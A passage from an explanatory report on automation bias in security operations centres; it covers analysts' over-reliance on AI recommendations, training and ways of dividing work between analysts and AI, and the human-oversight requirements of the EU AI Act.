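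Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, adds that 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. Their confidence is little evidence that they would do so. In the phishing trial, 46% of working analysts missed the attack that the AI had wrongly cleared. People also can't easily judge what they would have learned by doing the work themselves. Swimlane's chief executive, Cody Cornell, points out that analysts learn the fundamentals partly through routine work. Many analysts see the same work as an obstacle. In a 2025 report by the security company Abnormal AI, which Muncaster also cites, 73% said manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers.

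Instead of relying on these impressions, a SOC could test analysts every six months on a few old cases with known answers, without the AI. If the AI normally searches the logs and writes the investigation, hiding only its verdict lets analysts practice judging evidence but not finding it. Junior analysts in particular need some cases where they start from the alert alone.

### Training and the division of work

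Experienced people are less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A SOC that introduces a tool with a polished demonstration gives its analysts the same misleading start. Showing them real examples of the tool's mistakes in the first week would be a sensible precaution, since Malamas and Koutras found that people who met misleading advice early often stayed sceptical.

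The effects of a single training session are unlikely to last. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which airport screeners needed recurrent computer-based training to maintain their detection performance, and international rules require such training. The European Union also limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period. SOC analysts could likewise alternate between triage and other work, but 20 minutes would barely cover two alerts, so the airport limit is a poor guide to how long each period of triage should be.

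Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, offer the most specific advice for SOCs. They warn that automation can degrade analysts' cognitive skills, and propose four critical success factors for adopting it:

- task-based automation
- process-based automation
- appraisal of the automation's performance
- training for analysts in the automated systems

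The first two factors concern what a SOC automates, and the last two concern whether its staff know how well the automation works. Appraisal and training depend on each other, because analysts can't learn where a tool tends to fail unless someone has measured its failures. The factors are recommendations for keeping experienced analysts at the centre of the work, and they are not evidence of how much each one reduces automation bias.

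In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, the same researchers, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), asked 720 analysts about their preferences for human or automated handling at two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured either entirely human or fully automated work and showed little desire for anything in between. Tilbury and Flowerday advise SOCs to introduce automation gradually so that staff accept it.

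Few respondents wanted the most common design, in which the AI recommends and the analyst approves. This may be because it makes analysts responsible for decisions without having done the work behind them. However, the survey measured preferences, not performance, and people do not always prefer the arrangement in which they make the fewest mistakes.

A SOC could respect the preference by letting the AI close some alerts by itself and having analysts handle the others without seeing its verdict. Analysts would also do a blind check of a random sample of the AI's closures. Alternatively, the SOC could divide each case by type of work, with the AI gathering evidence and the analyst reaching the verdict. The growing use of the Companion in the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied suggests that analysts may accept this kind of shared work. No study has directly compared either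 arrangement with the usual "recommend and approve" design.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply each high-risk AI system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced" (quoted in Hunter and colleagues). The Act sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong advice, so a provider could arguably comply by supplying a warning and some training material, although the evidence that warnings work is weak.

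Most SOC tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act lists safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, but its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A SOC tool could still count as high-risk if it monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour or performance, which the Act also lists. This might include a system that scores employees as possible insider threats, or one that uses seeded test alerts to rate analysts.
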